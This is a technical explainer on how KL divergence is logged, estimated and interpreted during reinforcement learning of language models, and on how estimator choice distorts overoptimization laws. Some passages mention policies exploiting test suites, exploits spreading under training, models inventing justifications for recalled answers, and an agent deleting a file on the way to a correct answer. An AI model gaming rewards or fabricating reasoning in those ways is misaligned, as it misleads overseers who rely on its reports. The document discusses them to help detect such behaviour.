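Output length doesn't always grow. In the eight-stage NVIDIA run in *Scaling Up RL*, outputs first got shorter, because the context window held only about 8,000 tokens, and then got longer as validation scores improved. In the second stage, scores kept rising while length hardly changed. In the third, length jumped because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team then penalized outputs that did not end properly, which shortened them somewhat, but length rose again when it sampled more outputs per prompt.

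Other developers shorten outputs on purpose. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), training cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's outputs from about 3,700 tokens to between 1,600 and 2,000. Total KL could rise during such a run only if per-token KL roughly doubled or more.

The effect of extra tokens also depends on what they are. Once a text has repeated itself several times, the initial policy will usually predict another repetition with near certainty, so the repeated tokens add almost nothing to total KL and lower the per-token figure. A falling per-token KL can therefore be a sign that the policy is stuck in a loop. But if the initial policy has a 90% chance of stopping after each answer, a policy that always continues adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to total KL each time, so ten repeated answers add 23 nats.

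### What training libraries log

Before using a logged KL, a developer has to know what the software averaged. Hugging Face defines TRL's `kl` metric for GRPO as the average KL divergence between the model and the reference model "calculated on completions" (the outputs). This definition fits at least three different calculations.

Suppose a batch has two outputs, one of 1,000 tokens with a summed log ratio of 10 nats and one of 9,000 tokens with 18 nats.

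| Calculation | Result (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sum over each output, then average the outputs | 14 |
| Average over each output's tokens, then average the outputs | 0.006 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 0.0028 |

Multiplying the average over all tokens by the mean length of 5,000 tokens gives the correct total of 14 nats. Using the average of the two outputs' per-token averages would give 30 nats, because it gives each token in the short output nine times as much weight as each token in the long one. The safest check is to compute the sum by hand for a few saved outputs and compare it with the log.

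Some metrics with KL in their names compare the current policy with a recent one, not with the initial policy. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, part of that training library's documentation, defines `approx_kl` as the approximate divergence between the old and new policies, and twinkle-kit's metric of the same name compares the same two. Both measure the size of a recent update, which can stay small throughout a run even if the final policy is far from the initial one. Twinkle-kit also logs the largest KL at any single token, which helps to find spikes that an average hides.

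The sum should leave out the prompt, which the policy did not generate, and any padding after the end of the output. It should include the token that ends the output, because the policy also determines when the output stops.

An agent's transcript also contains text from tools, such as search results and program output. Given the same request, a tool returns this text with the same probabilities under either policy, so those probabilities cancel in the log ratio of the whole transcript. The correct sum therefore leaves out tool tokens. It includes the agent's commands, so it still reflects the policy's influence on what the tools return. If the software adds the difference between the two models' log probabilities for the tool text, the result is no longer a KL divergence and can be negative.

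Tool tokens can also distort the average KL per token. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens with a total KL of 20 nats and its tools return 8,000 more, the average is 0.010 nats over the agent's own tokens and 0.002 over the whole transcript. If the agent starts calling tools more often, the whole-transcript average falls further even if the agent writes exactly as before.

When an output reaches the length limit, the sum up to that point is still a valid sample for the KL of the truncated outputs, which can't exceed the KL of the full ones. The measurement goes wrong when these outputs are left out. To reproduce DAPO, the *TRL documentation* recommends masking truncated outputs so that they don't affect the update. Suppose 80% of outputs have 5,000 tokens, the rest run to DAPO's limit of 20,480, and per-token KL is 0.005 everywhere. The mean total is about 40 nats, but a KL metric that uses the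 same mask shows only 25. This error changes during a run if the share of truncated outputs does. The recommended settings also set β to zero, in which case TRL doesn't log KL.

### Where the divergence occurs

An average KL divergence of 0.005 nats per token could come from slight changes at every token or from large changes at a few. Several studies of models trained with verifiers suggest the latter.

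*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the next-token distributions of trained models and their initial models at each position in the trained models' outputs. It used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. This divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for a more tightly constrained GRPO model. It was highest at the beginning of an output and rose slightly again toward the end. The most divergent tokens probably account for a large share of the total KL, but these figures don't measure that share because KL has no upper limit.

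They also tracked a smaller model's divergence during training on a fixed set of texts written by the final checkpoint. Divergence rose steadily, and fastest at the tokens where it was already largest. Longer outputs can't explain this increase, because the texts stayed the same.

The changes usually involve tokens that were already likely under the initial model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models and found that training changed the most likely token at only about 1% to 4% of positions. The new top token was typically the base model's second most likely, and the base model's predictions were much less certain at these positions than elsewhere. If 4% of positions accounted for the whole 0.005 nats per token, each would have a KL of 0.125 nats, about the same as raising one of two equally likely tokens from 50% to 75%.

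A few tokens can also account for most of the improvement in accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

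The beginning mattered even more for Olmo-3-7B, where Wang and colleagues found that KL peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterward. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of opening with a paragraph break and "Okay" from 14% to 65%, a change that requires a KL of at least 0.68 nats. The researchers then had one model write the opening and the other continue from it.

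| Opening written by | Rest written by | Correct on MATH-500 | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% | 4,625 |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% | 8,380 |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% | 6,831 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% | 9,408 |

When continuing from an opening written by the base model, the trained model wrote 81% more than the base model but was barely more accurate. Most of the accuracy gain came from the opening, while much of the extra length came from later changes. Those later changes can still account for most of the total KL. A KL of 0.001 nats per token over 9,400 tokens would add 9.4 nats, almost fourteen times the minimum KL for the new opening.

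Some of the later divergence is clearly just wording. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* classified 9,099 inserted tokens that changed the text, in 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts. Ordinary wording accounted for 74.7% of these tokens, while pause words such as "Wait", openings and the prefix "Re" together accounted for only 2.6%. By contrast, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So".

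But words that look interchangeable can lead to different solutions. Meng and colleagues replaced about 173 tokens per output with the base model's choices as the DAPO model wrote. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 44.8% to below 8.5%, even though most of the replacements were reasonable in context. A divergent token's location, or even its meaning, is therefore a poor guide to whether it affects the answer.

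### KL of the final answer

A more direct approach is to measure KL on the part of the output that determines the reward. Many verifiers check only the final answer. Write z for the reasoning and a for the answer. The chain rule gives

KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(answer) + average KL of the reasoning among outputs with the same answer

By the data processing inequality, the KL of the answer is at most the KL of the whole output, and the KL of the verifier's pass-or-fail result is at most the KL of the answer.

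Suppose a policy gave the correct answer 20% of the time before training and gives it 80% of the time afterward, with the wrong answers keeping their relative frequencies. The KL of the answer is

0.8 · log(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 · log(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.83 nats

If the policy writes 4,000 tokens at 0.005 nats each, total KL is 20 nats. Only 0.8 nats of this comes from the change in answers. The other 19.2 nats, or 96%, come from changes in the reasoning among outputs with the same answer, which all get the same reward from the verifier. If the reference model is correct 20% of the time, even a policy that was always correct would have an answer KL of only log 5, or 1.6 nats. A network may need some of the changes in reasoning to improve its answers, but the reward doesn't depend on them directly.

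Answer-only KL could make some failures much easier to see. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training without answer keys, where the reward depends on the model agreeing with itself. One common version rewards an output if its answer matches the majority in its group. Accuracy often rose at first, then fell sharply as the number of different answers rapidly dropped. Eventually the model gave the same answer to entire batches of problems. Ye and colleagues counted distinct answers instead of measuring KL, but this kind of collapse would also raise answer-only KL. If the initial policy gave the repeated answer to a problem once in 1,000 outputs and the trained model always gives it, the answer KL for that problem is 6.9 nats. That would stand out in answer-only KL, where 0.83 nats is a large improvement, but could easily go unnoticed in a total KL of 50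 nats or more.

Developers can estimate answer-only KL by sampling many outputs per problem from the initial and trained policies and counting the answers. This doesn't require log probabilities, but the policies still have to generate all the reasoning. The estimate becomes infinite if the trained policy gives an answer that never appeared in the initial policy's samples. Grouping answers into correct and incorrect makes this less likely, but it also hides a switch from varied wrong answers to one repeated wrong answer. The method works when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but not when the task is to write an essay or a large program, because most of the output is then the answer.

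### Why the reasoning may still count

Discarding the reasoning makes sense only if nobody cares about it. The gold reward may depend on the reasoning even if the proxy reward depends only on the answer.

Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) give an example in *To Reason or to Fabricate*. They fine-tuned models mostly on the bare answers to medical exam questions, so that the models had seen the answers without learning to derive them, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. One model's accuracy on the MedQA benchmark rose from 49.5% to 61.2%. But among correct responses to the training questions, the reasoning was worse than before reinforcement learning. They attribute this to models recalling an answer and then inventing a justification. The answers in this comparison are all correct, so answer-only KL can't detect the decline.

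Reasoning can matter for safety too. A person who reads a policy's reasoning would want to know if it started planning to exploit a test suite, even if its final program still passed. An agent's steps before the final answer are actions, and deleting a file on the way to a correct answer is a change in behavior even if the verifier never checks for it. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answers on one set of prompts may also affect them on another.

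Total KL still isn't a good measure of those changes, because it combines them with many that don't matter. A new habit of writing "maybe" instead of "perhaps" can add as much to total KL as a new plan. Lin and colleagues point out that its sampling noise also grows with output length.

### Choosing an axis

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether controlling length would remove overoptimization, which might make the choice of axis less important. They trained their 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model with an added loss term that discouraged longer summaries. This changed the win rate at each KL. The model trained with the length term did better when they corrected win rates for length, but worse than the standard model at low KL. Win rates still rose and then fell as KL grew, and the length term may have made the decline worse. Length was therefore only one of the features that training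 could exploit, at least for short summaries and preference-based training.

They also found that an output's length explained more of the variation in its log ratio in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. Two policies with different constraints can therefore differ both in their KL and in how much of it reflects length.

The next table compares the three axes for a policy that writes 10,000 tokens per output.

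| Change in the policy | Total KL | Per-token KL | Answer-only KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length grew from 1,000 tokens, with per-token KL constant at 0.005 | Rises from 5 to 50 nats | No change | No change if the answers are the same |
| An exploit went from 1 in 10,000 outputs to half of them | Requires at least 3.9 nats | Requires at least 0.0004 nats | Requires at least 3.9 nats if the answer reveals the exploit, otherwise possibly zero |
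| The policy rewords its reasoning but gives the same answers | Rises | Rises | No change |

Per-token KL is useful for comparing how much two policies differ in style, but it is the weakest of the three measures for detecting an exploit, because a single decisive choice counts for less in the average as the output gets longer. It also makes no sense for best-of-n, which selects whole outputs. Total KL matches the published laws and keeps the guarantees about rare behaviors, though at 50 nats those guarantees are too loose to be very useful. Answer-only KL comes closest to measuring what a verifier rewards, but it misses changes in the rest of the output.

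Developers can wait until after a run to choose between total, per-token and answer-only KL. If they log total KL and mean length, they can compute per-token KL, and they can roughly estimate answer-only KL from saved outputs from both policies.

An experiment could test whether total KL or per-token KL better predicts gold reward. Gao and colleagues supported KL as an axis by showing that runs with different KL penalties fell on one curve. The equivalent test would be to train the same model against the same proxy with different length limits, such as 2,000 and 20,000 tokens. Total KL would be the better axis if gold reward peaked at the same total KL in both runs, and per-token KL would be better if it peaked at the same KL per token.

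## Estimating KL from samples

Every KL in a training log is an estimate, because the exact value is a sum over all possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to add up. If outputs can have any length, the sum has infinitely many terms, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out. Training software therefore samples some outputs, applies a formula to their probabilities and averages the results. The choice of formula hardly matters when the two policies are nearly the same, but after a long run it can change the reported KL by a factor of six or more.

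### Three formulas

For an output sampled from the policy, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy. When the aim is to measure KL from the start of a run, the reference is the initial policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates:

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of k1 is KL by definition, since −log r is the log ratio of policy to reference probability. An estimate whose average equals the true value is called *unbiased*. To see that k3 is unbiased too, average r over outputs from the policy:

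E[r] = Σ π(y) · π₀(y)/π(y) = Σ π₀(y) = 1

The extra term r − 1 therefore averages zero, so k3 has the same average as k1. This assumes the policy can produce every output the reference can.

Schulman added r − 1 to k1 to reduce noise. When k1 is unusually low, r − 1 is high, so the two partly cancel. Log r is never greater than r − 1, so k3 is never negative, whereas k1 is negative for every output that has become less likely. The k2 formula is biased, but only slightly when the outputs' probabilities have changed little. In that case log r is close to −δ, where δ is the relative change in an output's probability, and k2 averages about half the mean square of δ, which is the approximation to KL that explained the square root in the overoptimization laws.

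The earlier example, in which training moves two answers from 50/50 to 90/10, gives these values:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.56 | 5 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.368 |

The true KL is 0.368 nats, so k2 is 23% too low here. In other cases it is too high.

### What happens as KL grows

Gaussian distributions show how quickly the formulas diverge. Suppose the policy and the reference both have a variance of one and their KL is K. Their centers are then √(2K) apart, and k1 for a random sample from the policy is itself Gaussian, with mean K and variance 2K. The other results follow from this:

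- One k1 sample has a standard deviation of √(2K).
- The average of k2 is half the mean square of k1, or (K² + 2K)/2 = K + K²/2.
- The variance of r is exp(2K) − 1, and the variance of k3 is exp(2K) − 1 − 2K.

The table gives the average of each formula, plus or minus the standard deviation of one sample.

| True KL (nats) | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.14 | 0.01 ± 0.014 | 0.01 ± 0.014 |
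| 1 | 1 ± 1.4 | 1.5 ± 2.0 | 1 ± 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 60 ± 47 | 10 ± 22,000 |

All three estimators work at 0.01 nats, but k1 needs about 20,000 samples to get within 10% of the true value, while k2 and k3 need about 200. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that setting the negative values of k1 to zero makes an unbiased estimate biased. Doing this to each sample at 0.01 nats would give an average of about 0.06 nats, six times the true value.

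When the true KL is 10 nats, k2 averages 60 nats and k3 is useless. About four samples in a million have r above 22,000, and these contribute half of the average of r. A batch of 1,000 samples usually contains none of them, so r averages far less than 1 and k3 is around 9 nats. Occasionally a batch contains a sample with a log ratio of −12, for which r is about 163,000, and this sample alone adds 163 nats to the batch average of k3. Reducing the standard error of k3 to 1 nat would take 485 million samples, compared with 20 for k1.

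Schulman tested the formulas on Gaussians with KLs of 0.005 and 0.5 nats and concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2. In both tests, k3 also had less noise than k1, but according to the formulas above this advantage disappears at about 0.63 nats.

Equal variances are also a favorable case for k3. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, show that k3's variance is infinite if the policy's variance is at most half the reference's. They tested a policy with a standard deviation of 0.2 against a reference with a standard deviation of 1, where the true KL is 1.13 nats. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, k1 averaged between 1.12 and 1.14, while k3 averaged between 0.65 and 0.98. Reinforcement learning often makes a policy's outputs less varied, so k3 could plausibly underestimate the KL in a long training run.

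*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compared the formulas on random distributions over 100 options. With few samples, k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1. With many samples, k2's error stopped shrinking because of its bias, while k3's error kept shrinking and stayed below k1's. The KL in this test was roughly 0.5 nats, so the result is weak evidence of how the formulas compare when estimating the KL of a whole output after a long run.

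### One token at a time or the whole output

Applying the formula to each token and adding the results can avoid most of this trouble. By the chain rule, the sum is an unbiased estimate of total KL if each token's estimate is unbiased.

Suppose an output has 1,000 tokens, each with a KL of 0.01 nats and the Gaussian behavior described above. The total KL is 10 nats, but the estimates depend heavily on where the software applies the formula.

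| | Formula applied to the whole output | Formula applied to each token, then summed |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 10 ± 4.5 | 10 ± 4.5 |
| k2 | 60 ± 47 | 10.05 ± 0.45 |
| k3 | 10 ± 22,000 | 10 ± 0.45 |

The k1 estimator gives the same result whether it is applied to the whole output or to each token and then summed, because the log ratio of the output is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. For k2 and k3, this choice can determine whether the estimate is accurate or unusable. A paper that reports only "KL estimated with k3" therefore omits a detail readers need to judge the estimate. GRPO implementations normally apply k3 to each token.

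Real changes are spread less evenly across tokens than this. Several studies have found that training with verifiers concentrates its changes in a small share of tokens. If all 10 nats came from 20 of the 1,000 tokens, at 0.5 nats each, the sum of k2 would average 12.5, and the sum of k3 would have a standard deviation of 3.8, not much lower than k1's.

### Using the full next-token distribution

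A language model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary at each position, so we don't need to estimate the next-token KL from the one sampled token. Amini and colleagues sample outputs from the policy as usual, but they compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and add up the results. The sum is an unbiased estimate and is never negative, and they prove that its variance is no higher than that of k1. The only remaining randomness comes from which outputs are sampled.

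They tested the method on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning it to write positive movie reviews. They gave the model the first few tokens of 512 reviews and generated 4,000 continuations of each. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation with one or ten continuations per prompt.

| | One continuation | Ten continuations |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
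| k3, whole output | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact next-token KL | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

These deviations appear to be for an average over all the prompts. In the Gaussian case with a KL of 6.76 nats, the k1 estimate from one output has a standard deviation of 3.7. Averaging over 512 prompts reduces this to 0.16, the same value Amini and colleagues measured, so the formula √(2K) may be a fair guide to the noise in real text.

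Using exact next-token KLs cut the deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the number of outputs needed. The gain is useful but modest, because some continuations have a much higher sum of next-token KLs than others, and this difference accounts for most of the remaining variation.

The low figure for k3 is more worrying. Since k3 minus k1 equals r − 1, the gap of 0.48 nats means that r averaged 0.52 when it should have averaged 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, though missing a few rare samples with very high r would have the same effect. Either problem would make k3 look precise in many batches even though it was wrong.

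The exact calculation adds little computing time, but it can take a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an output of 30,000 tokens has 4.5 billion next-token probabilities. At two bytes per probability, each of the two models needs 9 gigabytes to store them, unless the software processes the output in pieces.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a *top-k* estimate to avoid computing the KL term for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, it computes the terms exactly for the k most likely tokens. It then draws one token from the rest, the tail, and adds that token's log ratio multiplied by the tail's total probability. This estimate of the next-token KL is unbiased for any k. It equals k1 when k = 0 and is exact when k is the size of the vocabulary.

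The tail term is needed for a correct value. In the two-answer example with k = 1, the exact part for answer A is 0.529 nats and the tail adds −0.161, so leaving out the tail would overstate KL by 44%. The tail mattered less in training. When Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, a forward KL penalty with k = 32 gave an average accuracy of 42.3% with the tail and 42.2% without it. A good training result is therefore no evidence that the logged KL is accurate. The reference in these runs was also a moving average of the policy's parameters, so the penalty did not measure KL from the initial policy.

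### Right value, wrong gradient

A penalty affects training through its gradient, and an estimate with the right value can have the wrong gradient. The correct gradient of KL is

∇KL = E[ log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π ]

The true gradient of the KL divergence accounts for how changing the policy also changes which outputs it samples. But when software differentiates a training loss that includes one of the formulas for estimating KL, it treats the sampled outputs as fixed. Tang and Munos work out the average gradient each formula gives in that case.

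For k1, the derivative is ∇log π. Its average is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always one, so the average is zero. The penalty therefore adds noise to the gradient but does not constrain the policy.

For k2, the derivative is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, which is exactly right, although the value of k2 is biased.

For k3, the derivative is (1 − r) · ∇log π. Its average is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward KL, which also pulls the policy toward the reference but with different strength. If a token is 1,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, the factor multiplying ∇log π is 6.9 for the correct gradient and 0.999 for k3. If it is 1,000 times less likely, the factors are −6.9 and −999.

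A penalty with k3 in the loss therefore only weakly discourages a rare behavior from becoming common, which is the change that matters most for overoptimization. As in the earlier exploit example, such a change adds much less to forward KL than to KL.

Software that adds up penalties for separate tokens introduces a further error. An early token affects the text that follows, and so the KL at later tokens, but the derivative of a per-token penalty ignores this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correct weight for each token in a KL penalty is the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the output. Even k2 gives an incomplete gradient if the software applies it token by token.

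These errors seem to matter little while KL is low. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL as the correct gradient. They then started with a large KL by training the same model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 made little progress. Gradients that also included each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster. Tang and Munos suspect long reinforcement learning runs could show similar differences, but did not test this.

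The 7-billion-parameter comparison in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* gave a similar result. With the same β, k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did. Runs with k3 sometimes had higher reward early and midway through training, but they were less stable. The paper adds that ProRL, a long run that periodically reset its reference policy, used k2 in the loss. The choice of estimator may help explain why some teams found a small penalty helpful and others did not.

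### Four ways to apply the penalty

Software can also subtract the estimate from the reward, where it does not need to be differentiated. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1 and outputs of at most 1,024 tokens.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Result |
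|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best test scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable, with lower test scores |

With k1 in the loss, training Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. When training was stable, the results were similar to those without a penalty, as would be expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero.

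The two-answer example helps explain the collapse with k3 in the reward. The policy has moved too far toward A, so the penalty should make B more likely. With k1, the penalty is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, and training moves the policy back toward B. With k3, the penalty is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, so training makes B even rarer, which raises r and increases the penalty for B further. Because k3 is never negative, it penalizes every output whose probability differs from the reference, including those the policy would need to produce more often to get closer to the reference.

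At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss raised Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests, in relative terms. Llama's scores rose by 16% and 4%, respectively. Shah and colleagues recommend using configurations with the correct gradient by default.

For long reasoning runs, Yao and colleagues argue against including the KL penalty in the reward with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which distorts the balance between reward and KL. They report a collapse in that setup and recommend adding the KL correction after computing the advantage. Shah and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation in their main experiments, so the two results are compatible.

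Zhang and Ba argue against penalizing a token at all for the KL of later tokens when outputs are long. In their search experiments, a method that used this penalty averaged 10.6% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. The correct gradient of a KL penalty may be too noisy in long outputs, or a KL penalty on whole outputs may be the wrong objective there, and their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

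When the gradient of the KL penalty is wrong, the penalty limits something other than the KL on the horizontal axis of the overoptimization laws, but the error does not make the logged KL wrong. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not change the curve of gold reward against KL, but they used PPO, where software normally subtracts k1 from the reward. A run with k3 in the loss limits forward KL at each token, so it may reach the same KL through different changes to the policy and may not follow the same curve. Two runs with the same β are also not comparable if one uses k2 and the other k3. Without a penalty, these gradient errors do not arise, and only errors in the logged value remain.

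### Outputs from an older policy

All the formulas assume that the outputs come from the current policy. In large runs they often come from a slightly older one, because some machines generate text while others update the parameters. If μ is the older policy, the average of k1 over its outputs is

E_μ[ log(π/π₀) ] = KL(μ ‖ π₀) − KL(μ ‖ π)

When the outputs come from an older policy, the logged estimate is that policy's KL minus the divergence between the older and current policies. Suppose KL has risen from 9 to 10 nats in the Gaussian case, with the policy moving steadily in one direction. The estimate from old outputs is 8.97 nats, which is below both true values. Old outputs also affect k3, because r no longer averages 1. Yao and colleagues note that k3 is unbiased only for outputs from the current policy.

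Amini and colleagues give the standard correction, which multiplies each output's estimate by the ratio π/μ. This is unbiased, but the ratio becomes very noisy for long outputs because it is a product over all tokens. In the Gaussian case, if the old and current policies are 2 nats apart, the ratio's variance is exp(4) − 1, or about 54. For measurement, it is easier to compute the KL with μ's own log probabilities and attribute it to the older policy, which gives a correct value for a slightly earlier point in the run.

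For training, DeepSeek corrected the k3 penalty in its V3.2 model with this kind of ratio. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), ordinary k3 gave unbounded gradients when a token was much less likely under the policy than under the reference. Zhang and Ba describe a similar fix, which multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current probability to the probability at sampling. On fresh outputs the ratio equals 1, so the value does not change, but its derivative adds k3 · ∇log π to the gradient. The total factor is then

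(r − 1 − log r) + (1 − r) = −log r

The large r terms cancel, leaving the correct factor log(π/π_ref). This corrects the penalty at each token but not its effect on later tokens.

Training on outputs from older policies can also change which penalties work. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles, using outputs from policies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it.

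### Differences between sampling and training software

Even with identical parameters, the program that generates text and the program that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities. A *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, makes the mismatch worse, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different subnetwork. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how DeepSeek made the training program reuse the subnetwork choices made during sampling.

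The KL estimate depends on which program computes the log probabilities. If the current policy's log probabilities come from the sampling program and the initial policy's log probabilities come from the training program, the logged KL includes the divergence between the two programs. A mismatch of 0.0005 nats per token adds 15 nats over 30,000 tokens. Developers can detect this by measuring KL before the first update, when it should be zero.

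Sampling settings can cause a similar problem. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities, so the policy that produces the text differs from the one in the training program. Discarding tokens also invalidates the proof that k3 is unbiased, because the reference can then produce outputs that the sampler can't. In the extreme case, the policy from the two-answer example always answers A. Then r is 0.5 and k3 is 0.19 for every sample, while the true KL is 0.69. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* gives a continuous version of this example with the same numbers.

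The error can be large in long outputs. Suppose the policy and the reference are identical, but at each step the sampler discards the least likely tokens, which together hold 5% of the probability. The KL of the sampled text from the full reference is then log(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats, per token, and 103 nats over 2,000 tokens. Summing k3 over those tokens gives 2.6 nats, and software that ignores the truncation and uses both models' full probabilities gives 0 nats.

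The right answer, 0 or 103, depends on whether the developer wants to measure the change in the model or in the text it generates. Overoptimization laws are about what training changed, so the cleanest approach is to sample without discarding tokens. If that is impractical, both policies should use the same set of allowed tokens. DeepSeek reused the sampler's set in training, according to *(모델 요약) DeepSeek-V3.2*, a Korean summary of the technical report.

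### Rounding errors

Limited numerical precision is a particular problem when two policies are nearly equal. Amos (2026), in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions*, shows that separately rounded log probabilities can come out identical, so their difference becomes zero. Even when the log ratio is accurate, k3 can fail because it subtracts two almost equal numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a log ratio of 10⁻⁸ gives zero for both k3 and its derivatives. Amos avoids much of this error by subtracting the models' raw scores before converting them to log probabilities, and by computing k3 from a series when the log ratio is small.

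Amos did not measure the effect of these arithmetic errors on training. The absolute errors are tiny in 32-bit arithmetic but larger in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart. If the raw scores (logits) are around 20, rounding gives the difference between two models' scores a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

Such errors are as often positive as negative, so with k1 they mostly average out over many outputs. But k2 and k3 are never negative, and the errors raise each by half their square on average, about 0.00125 nats per token. Over 30,000 tokens, this adds roughly 38 nats to the logged KL, even if the policy has not changed. Computing the log probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic doesn't help if the software has already rounded the scores.

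### What estimation errors do to a fitted law

The overoptimization laws use d, the square root of KL, and taking the square root of a noisy KL estimate introduces another bias. Because the square root is concave, the result is on average lower than the true d. If the estimate has a small variance V, the shortfall is about V/(8 · K^1.5), where K is the true KL. In the Gaussian case, if the estimate is the average of k1 over N outputs, V is 2K/N and the shortfall is about 1/(4N√K).

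With 100 outputs, the bias in d is only 0.0006 at 20 nats, where d is 4.47. At 0.1 nats it is 0.008, or 2.5% of d, and at lower KLs the estimate is sometimes negative and has no real square root. So the bias is mainly a problem at the beginning of a run, where gold reward rises fastest with d. Dropping the negative estimates makes the bias worse, because only the estimates that are too high remain.

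Developers should average KL over prompts and outputs before taking the square root to get d. If half the prompts have a KL of 1 nat and half have 19, the average KL is 10 nats and d is 3.16. Taking the square root for each prompt first and then averaging gives 2.68, which is equivalent to 7.2 nats. Sampling more outputs won't correct this error.

A bias that grows faster than KL distorts the whole curve. Suppose a run follows the earlier reinforcement learning law with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, so gold reward peaks at 0.90 when KL is 20.1 nats. If the developer logs k2 on whole outputs and the Gaussian formula K + K²/2 holds, the peak appears at 222 nats in the log.

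A fit to the early part of the run is also wrong. At true KLs of 4 and 10 nats, the logged values are 12 and 60 nats, and the gold reward is 0.72 and 0.85. Fitting the law to the logged values at these two points gives α = 0.361 and β = 0.122, which puts the peak at 49 logged nats. The developer would conclude that the run had already passed its peak, when it was only halfway to the true peak in nats. Stopping early here would lose little reward, because the curve is flat near the top. But a log that increasingly understates KL leads a developer to stop too late, as in the earlier example.

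Random noise is easier to deal with. In the Gaussian case, 1,000 fresh outputs from a checkpoint with a KL of 20 nats give a standard error of 0.2 nats with k1, or 1%. That is accurate enough for most purposes, and k1 doesn't depend on assumptions about rare outputs. For fitting a law, the simplest reliable method is to sample from saved checkpoints without discarding tokens, compute both policies' log probabilities with the same program, and sum k1 over each output. The exact next-token KL is better still if there is enough memory. If the trainer already logs a per-token k3, its sum can be used as a check. When that sum differs from k1 by much more than noise can explain, at least one of the two calculations is wrong.

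## From KL to training steps and compute

Developers plan a run in terms of steps and compute, but the overoptimization laws are functions of KL. To predict when gold reward will peak, developers need to know how fast KL grows during training. Alternatively, they could plot gold reward directly against steps, compute or proxy reward.

### KL growth in the original experiments

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps, so d = √KL grew roughly linearly. With strong penalties, KL levelled off. At the same step, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

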